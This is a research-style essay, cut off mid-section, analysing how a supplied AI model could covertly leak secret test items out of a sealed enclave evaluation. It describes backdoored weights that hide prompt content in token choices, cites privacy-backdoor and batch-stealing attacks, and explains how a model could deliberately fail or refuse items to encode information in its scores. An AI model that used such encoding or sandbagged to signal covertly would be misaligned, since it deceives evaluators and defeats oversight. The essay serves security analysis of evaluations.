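# How a supplied AI model could leak secret test questions from a sealed evaluation

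## The sealed evaluation and the gap that model weights leave

In a confidential AI evaluation, one organisation supplies an AI model and another supplies the test questions, without revealing the model's inner workings or the questions to each other. The model and questions go into a sealed computer, which runs the model on the questions and releases only the results both sides agreed to share. Companies, auditors and government institutes have been trying out such tests since 2024, and some researchers see them as a way for rival states to check each other's AI.

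A sealed evaluation could leak its questions even if nobody breaks the encryption. The organisation under test chooses the model, and the test has to output something. A dishonest organisation could therefore train a model to encode the questions it reads in its behaviour, so that anyone who knows the code could recover them from the output. No published experiment appears to have run this whole attack in a sealed computer. Researchers have measured several parts of it in similar settings, but the other parts are supported only by argument.

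### What each side hides

The *tested party* is the company or state that supplies the model and controls its contents. The *evaluator* supplies the *test items*, which are secret questions or tasks, along with any answer keys. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives each side a private set, the things it wants to keep from the other, and a required set, the things it needs to learn from the other. The paper defines a mutual privacy problem as one where each side's private set overlaps with the other's required set.

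The tested party first needs to keep its model's weights private. These are the file of numbers that defines the model, and a leading model's weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce. The evaluator's main secret is the test items. If the tested party obtains them, they can end up in the training data for its next model, by accident or otherwise, and a good score may then show memory rather than ability. Items about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous themselves. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators have reason to hide their methods too. Their example is Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel.

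For years, evaluators agreed to send their questions to the tested company's servers and trusted the company not to keep them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a survey which found that researchers had passed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models during ordinary testing. Some benchmark makers responded by holding back their best questions and testing proprietary models on ones they were more willing to expose.

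A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A starting number, the *seed*, determines the random choices. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short and similar across models, so most of the differences between models are in the weights.

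### An evaluation inside an enclave

The sealed computer is an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave.

The sealed evaluation begins with *attestation*. As the enclave starts, it takes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each party compares the signed hashes with the ones it expects. If the software is open and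 compiles to the same file every time, a party can compute the expected hashes itself. Each party also supplies a fresh random number that the signed statement must include, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

Both parties then load their files. The statement contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up, and each party uses it to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The tested party sends its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator sends its items and grading code. The attestation covers only the software unless someone has configured the enclave to hash the weights as well.

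Both parties must approve the code before anything runs. An agreed program, the *harness*, then feeds the items to the model, collects the outputs, grades them if that is part of its job, and releases the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand. Finally, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key to its encrypted memory, which makes anything left there unreadable. In this design, whoever rents and launches the machine gains one extra power, the ability to switch it off.

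Enclaves are attractive because they add little computing time. Rajore and colleagues timed the language model Llama 2 7B at 0.0535 seconds per sample on a graphics chip in its confidential mode and 0.0530 seconds without it. A purely cryptographic method, which needs no trusted hardware, took about 12 seconds per sample.

### The double-blind pilot of 2026

Until recently, nobody had tried a sealed evaluation with real secrets on both sides. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The rehearsal took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of machine time. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

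The real attempt came two years later. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast proprietary model from Google, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software the parties used to submit code and approve each other's.

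Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains to test how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts per language and 12,000 private ones for the official test. The pilot drew on a reserve that no model had processed, including prompts on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute followed with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. Both evaluations ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's main memory.

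A tested party may regard parts of its inference code as a trade secret, but the evaluator must be sure that the code won't copy the test items to an outside address. Trask, Messing and colleagues observe that any such program breaks down into smaller and smaller functions, and that the smallest, such as adding two tables of numbers, aren't secret. The tested party can therefore hide parts of its code if the enclave checks that those parts call only functions on an approved list. No function on the list can send data over a network or write it anywhere that would let it leave the enclave. The same rule lets an evaluator hide its grading code.

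The pilot followed the rule only partly. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions, and rewriting it with open-source ones was too large a job for the project, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the set-up anyway. The technical report also acknowledges other weaknesses. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

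The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud operator would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to look inside. In the pilot, the cloud operator and the tested party were the same company, and verification also went through that company. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind was unable to see either the prompts or the responses. There is no sign that this is false. But the approved list gave AVERI no assurance about the uninspected code, so AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other defences and on Google's good faith.

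### One number instead of a transcript

Another design releases much less information. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves and tested on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The evaluator's code runs against the model inside a sandbox, a walled-off area within the enclave, and produces a single aggregate result. The enclave then signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset, and publishes it in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

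*Attestable Audits* releases a single figure to everyone, whereas in the pilot AVERI received the model's outputs, decrypted them and had its staff judge them. The general description of the pilot's framework says that only aggregate metrics go to the evaluator, but a person or program has to read the answers to hazardous requests in order to judge them.

Schnabl and colleagues mention covert channels. Their protocol requires statelessness, meaning every session starts in a fresh enclave with blank memory, so that traces of one user's prompts can't reach the next user. Their sandbox stops hostile code in the model or the audit from tampering with the measurements. Neither protection addresses a message carried in the result itself.

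### What the attestation leaves open

Even if the hardware is secure, all the code is on the approved list, and the attestation includes a hash of the weights, the evaluator still doesn't know what the weights compute. It knows only that a particular program ran a particular set of weights and never opened a network connection.

A hash identifies a file without describing its contents. The evaluator can use it to confirm that the same weights appear elsewhere, such as in the product customers use, but a model with a hidden code also has a valid hash. The approved list doesn't help either, because it covers only single operations. An honest model answers a chemistry question by multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A model that has learned to answer in nine sentences when the question names a certain compound, and in eight when it doesn't, does the same, and its tables can be exactly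 the same size. A reviewer who logged every function call could find the same kinds of calls for both models. Only the numbers differ, and the arrangement is designed to keep those numbers secret. Experiments have shown that training can put such habits into a model's weights.

Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that hidden code does not send data out if it calls only non-sending functions. This is right about direct sending, but an evaluation also deliberately releases the model's behaviour, in full or in summary, and the argument doesn't cover that route.

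The design builds on a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. Each types a number into an enclave running a program that both have read. The program outputs who has more, and the machine then wipes itself. Model weights don't fit this example well. They enter the enclave as data, like a bank balance, but they determine how the model responds to every possible question, so they are more like a program that the other side has not read.

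### Covert channels and side channels

The problem is much older than language models. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways it could do so, such as writing to a file or sending a message to another program. The program could also vary how heavily it used a shared machine, so that an accomplice could decode a message from changes in the machine's speed. It could also hide information in the customer's bill.

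Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody had intended for communication, such as the machine's load. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel open to abuse, and a benchmark score is much like the bill. The term is now used more loosely, and a *covert channel* commonly means any path that a program deliberately uses to send information that the path was not meant to carry. In a sealed evaluation, the sender is the *encoder*, the behaviour in the weights that turns what the model reads into a signal. The *carrier* is the observable quantity that holds the signal, such as a score, a refusal, the length of an answer or the choice of a word.

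A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information from a program. The classic example is a chip whose power draw varies with the secret key it is using. Much of the security research on enclaves deals with such leaks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list one as an open problem for larger systems, where the timing of messages between graphics chips could reveal facts about the model.

The same physical quantity can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. Running time is a side channel if long questions take longer to process, and a covert channel if the designer built the weights to lengthen certain answers as a signal. An eavesdropper on a side channel can use only what the hardware happens to give off, while the designer of a covert channel chooses what to send, builds in repetition to overcome noise, and knows how to decode the result. A carrier that looks too weak to matter as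 a side channel may therefore still be worth worrying about as a covert channel.

### Who could read the signal

A signal leaks information only if someone reads it. The tested party trained the encoder and knows the code, so it only needs to see whatever carries the signal.

Published scores are the easiest case. Under a protocol like *Attestable Audits*, the result goes into a public log, where the tested party can read it. Even without a log, evaluators normally tell a company how its model did, because a major purpose of evaluation is to find problems the company can fix.

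Transcripts contain far more information, and the tested party has a legitimate reason to ask for them, because anything that leaves the enclave could carry its own secrets. A hostile evaluator might write grading code that copies out pieces of the weights, and researchers have shown that enough carefully chosen queries can recover parts of a proprietary model from its outputs. Bucknall and colleagues note that model owners may also demand proof that an evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and that watching the evaluator closely enough to get this proof could expose the test items. If the tested party reviews only the answers, the ordinary exposure shrinks, but an encoder in the weights would still leak the prompts by putting them into the answers.

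The host of the machine may see something without anyone's permission. Encryption hides the content of traffic to and from an enclave, but not its timing or, unless somebody pads it, its volume. The host can also see power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a chip draws more power while a model takes in its prompt than while it writes the answer, which suggests that a power meter could give a rough idea of how long the model spent on each. How precise these estimates would be for an evaluation in practice would have to be measured.

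AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the outputs in the pilot, so Google saw no transcripts, according to both Google and OpenMined. The technical report gives no scores. Google could still have learned from anything AVERI may have told it about the results, and from what a cloud operator can see from outside the enclave: when the enclave started and stopped, the volume and timing of encrypted traffic, and the power the machine drew. Trask, Messing and colleagues don't discuss what the operator can see. Nothing suggests that Google trained a signal into the model or looked for one. But a less honest owner in the same position would have controlled both the weights that could send a signal and the building where it could be detected. A host with no tie to the model's owner would have removed the owner's control of the building.

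Contracts and reputation give companies and auditors some of the protection that the technology doesn't, but they would protect rival states much less. Scher and Thiergart consider agreements under which states such as the United States and China test each other's models to make sure that neither is racing ahead. They expect well-resourced attempts to cheat, and they doubt that present chips could withstand them, since Nvidia did not design its confidential mode against advanced physical attacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of that work repeats the doubt about the chips and adds that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than the tests. Leaked test items would harm a state in more ways than spoiling a benchmark. They could show a rival what the state's weapons experts know and which abilities worry them, and could help the rival train its next model to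 fail the questions that test for those abilities. Better chips would not close this gap, because the items would leak through results that the chips release correctly.

### Counting the leak in bits

The severity of a leak depends on how much information can get out, which is measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish, so 10 bits can single out one possibility among 1,024.

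This sets a limit that holds whatever code the tested party uses. If the receiver can distinguish *M* different outcomes, one observation carries at most log₂(*M*) bits. Each outcome leads the receiver to one best guess, so *M* outcomes allow at most *M* different guesses. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities, the chance of guessing it correctly is therefore at most *M*/*K*, and the receiver can be certain of guessing correctly only if *M* is at least *K*.

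In the millionaires example, the program has two possible announcements, so each round reveals at most log₂(2), or one bit. A millionaire who cheats by entering three million instead of the true balance learns whether the other has more than three million, which is still only one bit. But the bits add up over repeated rounds, because each round doubles the number of possible outcomes. Twenty rounds with well-chosen false balances are enough to find any balance up to about a million dollars to the exact dollar.

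Suppose an evaluation has 500 secret items, the number that Schnabl and colleagues used per benchmark. The harness cuts each answer off at 1,000 tokens, and answers average 300, so the model writes about 150,000 tokens in all. Rajore and colleagues score each item with one bit, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and define accuracy as the average of these bits. If only the average leaves the enclave, the receiver sees one of 501 possible values, from 0 to 500 correct, so the ceiling on what can leak is log₂(501), just under 9 bits. If the harness releases the mark for every item, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns and the ceiling is 500 bits. Releasing full transcripts raises the ceiling much further.

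The ceiling assumes that the model can produce any outcome it aims for and that the receiver can tell neighbouring outcomes apart. Random sampling makes it harder to produce an exact outcome. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three machine set-ups and got accuracies of 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent, a difference they attribute to sampling. On 500 items, the highest and lowest scores differ by 20 correct answers. If the receiver could trust only differences of about that size, about 25 of the 501 outcomes would remain distinguishable, and the ceiling would fall below 5 bits. This probably understates the possible leak, because a tested party that wanted to send a clear signal could train its model to put nearly all the probability on one token at each step, leaving very little for sampling to randomise.

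## How weights can be made to encode what the model reads

An encoder in a model's weights has three tasks. It must choose what to convey about the test item, because an answer rarely has room for the whole question. It must turn that choice into symbols, such as a string of bits. It must then express the symbols in something the receiver can observe, while the model still does its ordinary job. Separate parts of the model need not handle these tasks. Training adjusts all the weights together until the answers carry the message, without changing the program that runs the model.

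In an early example, *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) built classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) whose output also reveals the answer to a hidden question. One of them looks at a photo of a face and gives the probability that the person is smiling, but the same number also reveals whether the person is white. The simplest version combines two classifiers. It multiplies the official answer, 0 or 1, by 0.8 and the hidden answer, also 0 or 1, by 0.2, then adds them to get 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Anyone who rounds the result gets the official answer, while the model's owner can read both answers from the unrounded number. A model built this way would look odd to an inspector, but the researchers also trained standard image networks to do both jobs at once, and most of these did the official job about as well as networks trained only for that job.

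### A two-group token code

A language model can hide more information in its output than the smile detector can in its single number, because a language model chooses a new token at every step and usually has several good options.

Suppose the tested party divides the model's vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. "This" and "question" are in group 0, and "The" and "problem" are in group 1. To learn each item's subject, the tested party assigns 00 to biology, 01 to chemistry, 10 to hacking and 11 to physics. A model trained on this code would begin its answer to a chemistry item with "This problem" and its answer to a hacking item with "The question". All four openings are ordinary English. The receiver can decode them with only the list of groups, without the item or the model.

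At some positions, the model has almost no choice of token. After "carbon dioxide and carbon", for example, little fits except "monoxide", and if that word is in the wrong group, the model must either send a wrong bit or write something strange. With four groups, each token would carry two bits instead of one, but the model would run into this problem more often because each group would hold only a quarter of the vocabulary.

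### TrojanStego

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) put a two-group code into the weights of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B, which have about 8 billion weights each. They did this by fine-tuning the finished models, which means training them further. Even-numbered tokens stood for 0 and odd-numbered tokens for 1. The attacker they have in mind publishes a useful-looking model, waits for a company to run it on confidential documents, and reads the text that the company then publishes. Like the tested party in a sealed evaluation, this attacker has no access to the machine that runs the model.

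Each prompt contained the label "Key:", four lowercase letters and an ordinary request, such as how to get a harbour berth for a sailboat. A separate instruction told the model never to mention the key. Standard text encoding uses 8 bits for each letter, so the key became a 32-bit message, which the model had to encode in the first 32 tokens of its answer.

In early trials, the researchers also tried a code without fixed groups, in which the model picks its most likely token to send a 1 and another plausible token to send a 0. To decode the message, the receiver has to recompute the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt. When the receiver didn't know the key in the prompt, decoding worked no better than chance. The receiver in a sealed evaluation doesn't know the prompt either, so fixed groups are the better choice there.

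The table below gives the percentage of tests in which all 32 bits were recovered correctly, using keys that were not in the training data. Familiar prompts are requests from the training set. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model and type of fine-tuning | Familiar prompts | New prompts | Familiar prompts, vote over 3 answers | Familiar prompts, vote over 5 answers |
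|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, full | 87.4 | 56.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 8B, LoRA | 89.9 | 26.7 | 97 | 99 |
| Ministral 8B, full | 78.0 | 59.7 | 97 | 99 |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 65.9 | 15.2 | 87 | 99 |

The paper's headline figure, 87.4 percent, is the best result for full fine-tuning. LoRA did slightly better with Llama on familiar prompts, reaching 91.4 percent with keys from training, but did much worse on new ones. A tested party's results would probably fall between the two columns. It can't train on the secret items, but it may well know their format and style, since benchmark makers such as MLCommons publish thousands of practice prompts.

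The errors seem to cluster in a few messages. On familiar prompts, the fully fine-tuned Llama got 99.2 percent of individual bits and 87.4 percent of whole messages right. If the errors were independent, only about 77 percent of messages would have been entirely correct.

Voting corrects most of these errors. The model answers several times with the same key in the prompt, and the receiver takes the majority value for each bit. In an evaluation, this would normally require several answers to each item. One long answer might be enough, though, because the models repeated the key as they kept writing, and Llama still got about 96 percent of the bits right on the third copy.

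### Text around the key

Meier and colleagues also changed the prompts. Replacing "Key" with "Password" or "Secret" made little difference, and neither did putting unrelated text before the prompt. With keys of 40 to 64 bits, longer than any in training, between 80.4 and 88.5 percent of the bits were correct. But surrounding the key with a few hundred words from Wikipedia reduced the share of correct bits from 96 to 71 percent.

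They describe 71 percent as still high, given that the training included no such prompts, and they take 50 percent as the rate for random guessing. That baseline is too low. In the standard code, every lowercase letter begins with 011, so 12 of the 32 bits are the same for every key. Some of the other bits are also more often 0 than 1. A model that had lost the key but sent the most common value for each bit would get about 71 percent right. The result is what we would expect if the model had lost the key, though it doesn't prove that it had. This matters for sealed evaluations because the parts of a test item worth stealing usually have other text around them.

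### The cost in quality, and whether people notice

The code made the models worse at some tasks. The fully fine-tuned Llama lost 11.3 percent on MMLU-Pro and BBH, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and lost nothing on two other benchmarks. The largest losses, up to 19.4 percent for Llama and 55.3 percent for Ministral, came on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about the format of its answer. The researchers suspect that strict instructions leave too few tokens to choose from. Answers also became shorter, from an average of 235 tokens to about 146 for Llama, because the training examples were short. An attacker with more computing time could avoid the shortening.

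An experiment by Meier and colleagues gives little support to the claim in their abstract that their models can evade human detection. Three employees of their university group judged 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a compromised model, and 200 single answers, half of them compromised. By majority vote, they picked the compromised answer in 91 percent of the Llama pairs and 86 percent of the Ministral pairs. With single answers, they were right 79 percent of the time for Llama and 80 percent for Ministral, where guessing would give 50 percent. Odd spellings and misplaced capital letters were common clues.

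These annotators knew that some answers came from a compromised model, and they had been told to look for unusual words and unnatural phrasing. People who suspect nothing would probably notice less, though the study didn't test this. But an evaluator who takes this attack seriously is in the same position as the annotators, so their success is evidence that this encoder could be detected in a sealed evaluation if a person reads the transcripts. If a program grades the answers inside the enclave and releases only the scores, nobody will see the misplaced capitals.

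### Newer models

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trained the odd-even code into similar models again and recovered the whole key in 17 to 63 percent of cases. This range is close to the new-prompts column above and probably a better guide than 87.4 percent to what an attacker can expect.

They then replaced odd and even numbers with groups based on how the model represents tokens internally. This made the code easier for the model to learn and harder for an outsider to work out than the odd-even rule, which a simple program could learn from examples. Recovery rose from 17 to 30 percent for Llama 8B with LoRA, from 24 to 43 percent for Ministral, and from 9 to 19 percent for the much larger Llama 70B. The low figure for Llama 70B is weak evidence about the effect of size, because that model trained on only a fifteenth as many examples.

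Accuracy depended heavily on the style of the prompt. One version of Ministral sent 78 percent of keys correctly on requests like those in its training, 61 percent on a different collection of general instructions, and none when asked to summarise a Wikipedia passage. Some models that had trained on Wikipedia passages performed much better when the style changed. If a tested party guessed wrong about the form of the test items, its encoder might send nothing useful.

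Later work reduced the damage to the models. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models, including the newer Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, to send four-character keys made of any letters, digits or common symbols. There are about 81 million such keys, compared with 457,000 keys of four lowercase letters. The models got 96.8 to 97.8 percent of bits right and sent 37.5 to 61.5 percent of keys without error. The researchers stopped training once about half the keys were getting through, so the method can probably do better. Average scores over six benchmarks fell by 6.4 points for Ministral, the largest drop, and by 0.8 for Phi-4, the smallest. Phi-4's drop would be easy to miss, and its score on a test of school mathematics didn't change.

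### Longer messages

The keys in these experiments are tiny compared with a test item, but ordinary text can hide far more. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) run the text they want to hide through a language model and record where each token ranks among the model's predictions, with 1 for the most likely. They then have the model write about something else, choosing each token so that its rank matches the next number in the list. This can turn a text attacking Julius Caesar into a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. A receiver who has the same model and the secret prompt that started the recipe can run the process backwards and recover every word.

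The method works best on predictable text, and hiding a random string of characters produces gibberish. Test items are mostly plain language, so they should hide well. However, Norelli and Bronstein control the program that picks each token. In a sealed evaluation, both sides approve that program as part of the code, and weights alone can't carry out the procedure as published. Their result shows that a whole question can fit inside an answer, but not that a model can learn to hide one there.

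### From a marked key to an unmarked question

In the fine-tuning experiments, the model also doesn't have to choose what to convey. The label points to four characters, and the model copies them into its code. A test item has no label and may be hundreds of tokens long, most of them not worth stealing. The model would have to pick out useful details, such as the name of a compound, from stock phrases such as "which of the following". It couldn't send the whole item, because at one bit per token and 8 bits per letter, a 300-token answer can carry only 37 letters.

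The tested party could choose what information the model encodes before training it, as the designers of the smile detector did. For example, it might list 1,024 compounds and train the model to report which one an item mentions. Each report takes only 10 bits, but it can't reveal anything the tested party didn't think to ask about.

Alternatively, a model could learn during training which parts of its input to send. In *Vicious Classifiers*, Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022) trained a classifier together with a second network, a decoder, that tries to reconstruct the private input from the classifier's output. The classifier stayed almost as accurate as one trained without the decoder. Nobody has to mark the important parts of the input, because the classifier learns to send whatever helps the decoder most. This method is the closest precedent for leaking an unmarked test item. But a classifier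 outputs a short list of numbers, while a language model would have to hide its message in readable prose.

No published experiment seems to have shown one language model picking out the core of an unmarked question, compressing it, and encoding it in a fluent answer. Language models summarise questions well when asked, but here the model would have to settle on a summary and convert it to bits without writing down the summary or the bits. That sounds hard for an 8-billion-weight model with a little extra training. But Meier and colleagues used only about 150 hours of graphics-chip time for training, and a company or state that builds leading models could use vastly more, so I would not take the lack of a demonstration as evidence that it can't be done.

 

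### Other attacks through a supplied model

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows another way for a supplied model to capture people's data, using traps in its weights that store examples from later training. Each trap is a unit that computes *h* = *w*·*x* + *b* from an input *x* and stays inactive for almost every input. When a training example activates the unit, the training step changes *b* by some amount and *w* by that amount times *x*, so dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b* gives *x*. The same step lowers *h* so far that the unit never activates again, which keeps the example in the weights until training ends. Feng and Tramèr used these traps in BERT, an older language model, to recover whole questions from the training data, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?"

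In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did something similar with models of 3 to 32 billion weights, without needing to see the weights afterwards. They trained a model to recite questions from its training when given a special instruction. After somebody else fine-tuned the model on 5,000 private examples, it responded to the instruction by reciting up to 76.3 percent of the private questions word for word, and up to 94.9 percent when the attacker knew how the questions began.

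Another group of attacks exploits batching, in which a computer runs several people's requests through a model together to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds a few operations to a model's graph, the list of calculations it performs. When an attacker's request contains a trigger phrase, these operations copy another user's output into the attacker's. This works every time the trigger fires. With the best setting for each model, a variant that makes the model repeat the other user's question succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of trials.

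Batches can leak even if nobody has tampered with the model. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied a design in which parts of the model, called experts, each accept a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. If an attacker's guess matches the victim's token, the two tie for the last place in an expert, and their order in the batch decides which one gets it. The attacker can detect this in the output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 short messages, but the target was a two-layer test model, and the attacker had a copy of the weights and controlled the batch.

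| Attack | What the attacker must alter | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues: token code | Weights only | A view of the answers |
| Feng and Tramèr: data traps | Weights only | The victim trains the model on the secret data, and the attacker then gets the weights or, for simple models, can query it |
| Zhang and colleagues: recited training questions | Weights only | The victim fine-tunes the model on the secret data, and the attacker can then query it |
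| Küchler and colleagues: copying within a batch | The model's graph, which is code | A request in the same batch as the victim's |
| Yona and colleagues: ties between tokens | Nothing, if the model already uses this design | A copy of the weights, control of the batch and many repeated queries |

Only the token code applies to an evaluation that runs approved code and only asks the model questions. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, so a data trap can't store anything in them. Data traps would become a danger if an evaluator fine-tuned the model on secret items and the tested party could later access the fine-tuned model. Batch attacks would become a danger if the tested party could add its own requests to the evaluator's batches. Küchler and colleagues warn that their attack might defeat enclaves that process several parties' data in one batch.

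They also wrote a program that checks a model's graph for such leaks. It traces which inputs can affect which outputs and treats the weights as harmless constants. Of 1,680 public model files, it proved 361 safe for the input sizes tested and found accidental leaks in 269, all from a rounding step that depended on the whole batch. An encoder in the weights would pass, because the program only checks whether one person's question affects another person's answer. With an encoder, each answer still depends only on its own question, as it does in an ordinary model.

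## Scores and refusals as signals

A receiver who sees only a score can't read a token code, but the model's behavior also affects the score. For each item, the model can give the answer it rates most likely, give one it rates as wrong, or refuse. The tested party can train it to choose among these based on the item's content.

The model fully controls whether it refuses. It has less control over whether it answers correctly, because it doesn't see the answer key and some of its best answers will be wrong. It can more reliably answer wrongly on purpose. For example, if its first choice is right on 90 percent of four-option questions and it instead picks one of the other three options at random, it will be right only about 3 percent of the time.

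### Ceilings for different kinds of result

In the 500-item evaluation, the total number correct could carry at most just under 9 bits of information, and a list of individual marks could carry at most 500 bits. A single pass or fail result can carry at most 1 bit.

Suppose the harness reports how many items the model answered correctly and how many it refused. With no refusals, the number correct can be anything from 0 to 500, which gives 501 possibilities. With one refusal there are 500, with two there are 499, and so on down to a single possibility when the model refuses everything. These add up to 501 × 502 / 2 = 125,751 possible pairs, or about 17 bits.

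Reporting a separate score for each subject further raises the limit on how much information the scores can leak. With ten subjects of 50 items each, each subject score has 51 possible values and can carry up to 5.7 bits, so the ten together can carry up to 57 bits.

| What the receiver sees | Possible results | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Total correct | 501 | 9.0 |
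| Total correct and total refused | 125,751 | 16.9 |
| Ten subject scores | 51¹⁰ | 56.7 |
| Right or wrong for each item | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 |
| Right, wrong or refused for each item | 3⁵⁰⁰ | 792 |

The "aggregate metrics" in Trask and colleagues' framework could mean a single pass-or-fail result or a set of ten subject scores, but the subject scores could carry 57 times as much information.

### A total as a count of items

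A model can reach these ceilings only if it can aim for any result, and usually it can't. Benchmarks commonly put each item in a fresh prompt, so the model answers item 200 without seeing the 199 before it. It can't tell how many items it has already got right, or even that this is number 200.

Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model gets item *x* right and 0 if it doesn't. The total is then

*S* = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*₅₀₀).

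The tested party can shape *f* through training, but it can't stop the harness from adding up 500 separate decisions. If the model succeeds only on items with some chosen feature, *S* equals the number of items with that feature.

Suppose the tested party wants to know how many items are about hacking, and the true number is 120. It trains the model to answer hacking items as accurately as it can and all others wrongly. With the accuracy figures above, the model gets about 108 of the 120 hacking items right and about 13 of the other 380 right by accident, 121 in total. The receiver knows roughly how often both kinds of error happen and can correct for them. If the errors are independent, the corrected estimate will typically be off by five or six items.

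Refusing the other items works better than failing them, because it removes accidental right answers and cuts the typical error to three or four items. If the harness also reports refusals, and the model always recognises a hacking item, the count is exact. For example, 380 refusals would mean 120 hacking items, however hard they were. The model can also answer two questions at once by refusing items with one feature and deliberately failing items with another.

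If a count like this shows that nearly a quarter of the test is about hacking, the company knows what to train for. The company could also choose a much narrower feature, such as "this item closely matches one of the 10,000 questions on our list of guesses". The total would then show how many of its guesses were good, but not which ones.

But a total can't reveal a question's text if the model sees each item alone, because any one item changes the total by at most 1, whatever it contains. The total reaches the 9-bit ceiling only if the receiver initially considers every count from 0 to 500 equally likely. If each item independently had an even chance of having the feature, the count would fall between 228 and 272 about 95 percent of the time, and the receiver would learn only about 5.5 bits.

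A list of marks lets the same model report one yes-or-no fact about each item. The receiver might learn that item 37 is about hacking and item 38 isn't, but wouldn't have the text of either.

### Items that share a context

Some harnesses put several questions in one prompt or run the whole test as one conversation. The model's response to one question can then depend on the content of another, which gives it far more control over what the total score signals.

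If all 500 items are in a single conversation, a model could use its number of refusals to reveal what one item contains. For example, the first item might mention compound number 173 on a list of 256 that the tested party drew up beforehand. The model then refuses exactly 173 of the remaining 499 items, and a receiver who sees the total can look up the compound. The total carries 8 bits about the first item, whereas that item could have changed the total by only 1 if the model had no memory between items. The model would have to keep count, but its earlier refusals would still be in the conversation. Nobody seems to have trained a model to do this.

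Smaller groups fall in between. If the harness puts ten items in each prompt, the total is the sum of 50 group scores, each from 0 to 10. What the model reads in one item can now change the total by up to 10, but the model still answers each group without seeing the others.

Shared context matters most when the harness releases individual marks. The model could then use its marks on items 2 to 500 to spell out the text of item 1. At 8 bits per letter, 499 marks can encode 62 letters, enough for a short question.

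### Probabilities and losses

An item marked right or wrong contributes only 0 or 1 to the score. Scores based on the model's probabilities don't have this limit, so a receiver who gets enough decimal places can learn much more from them.

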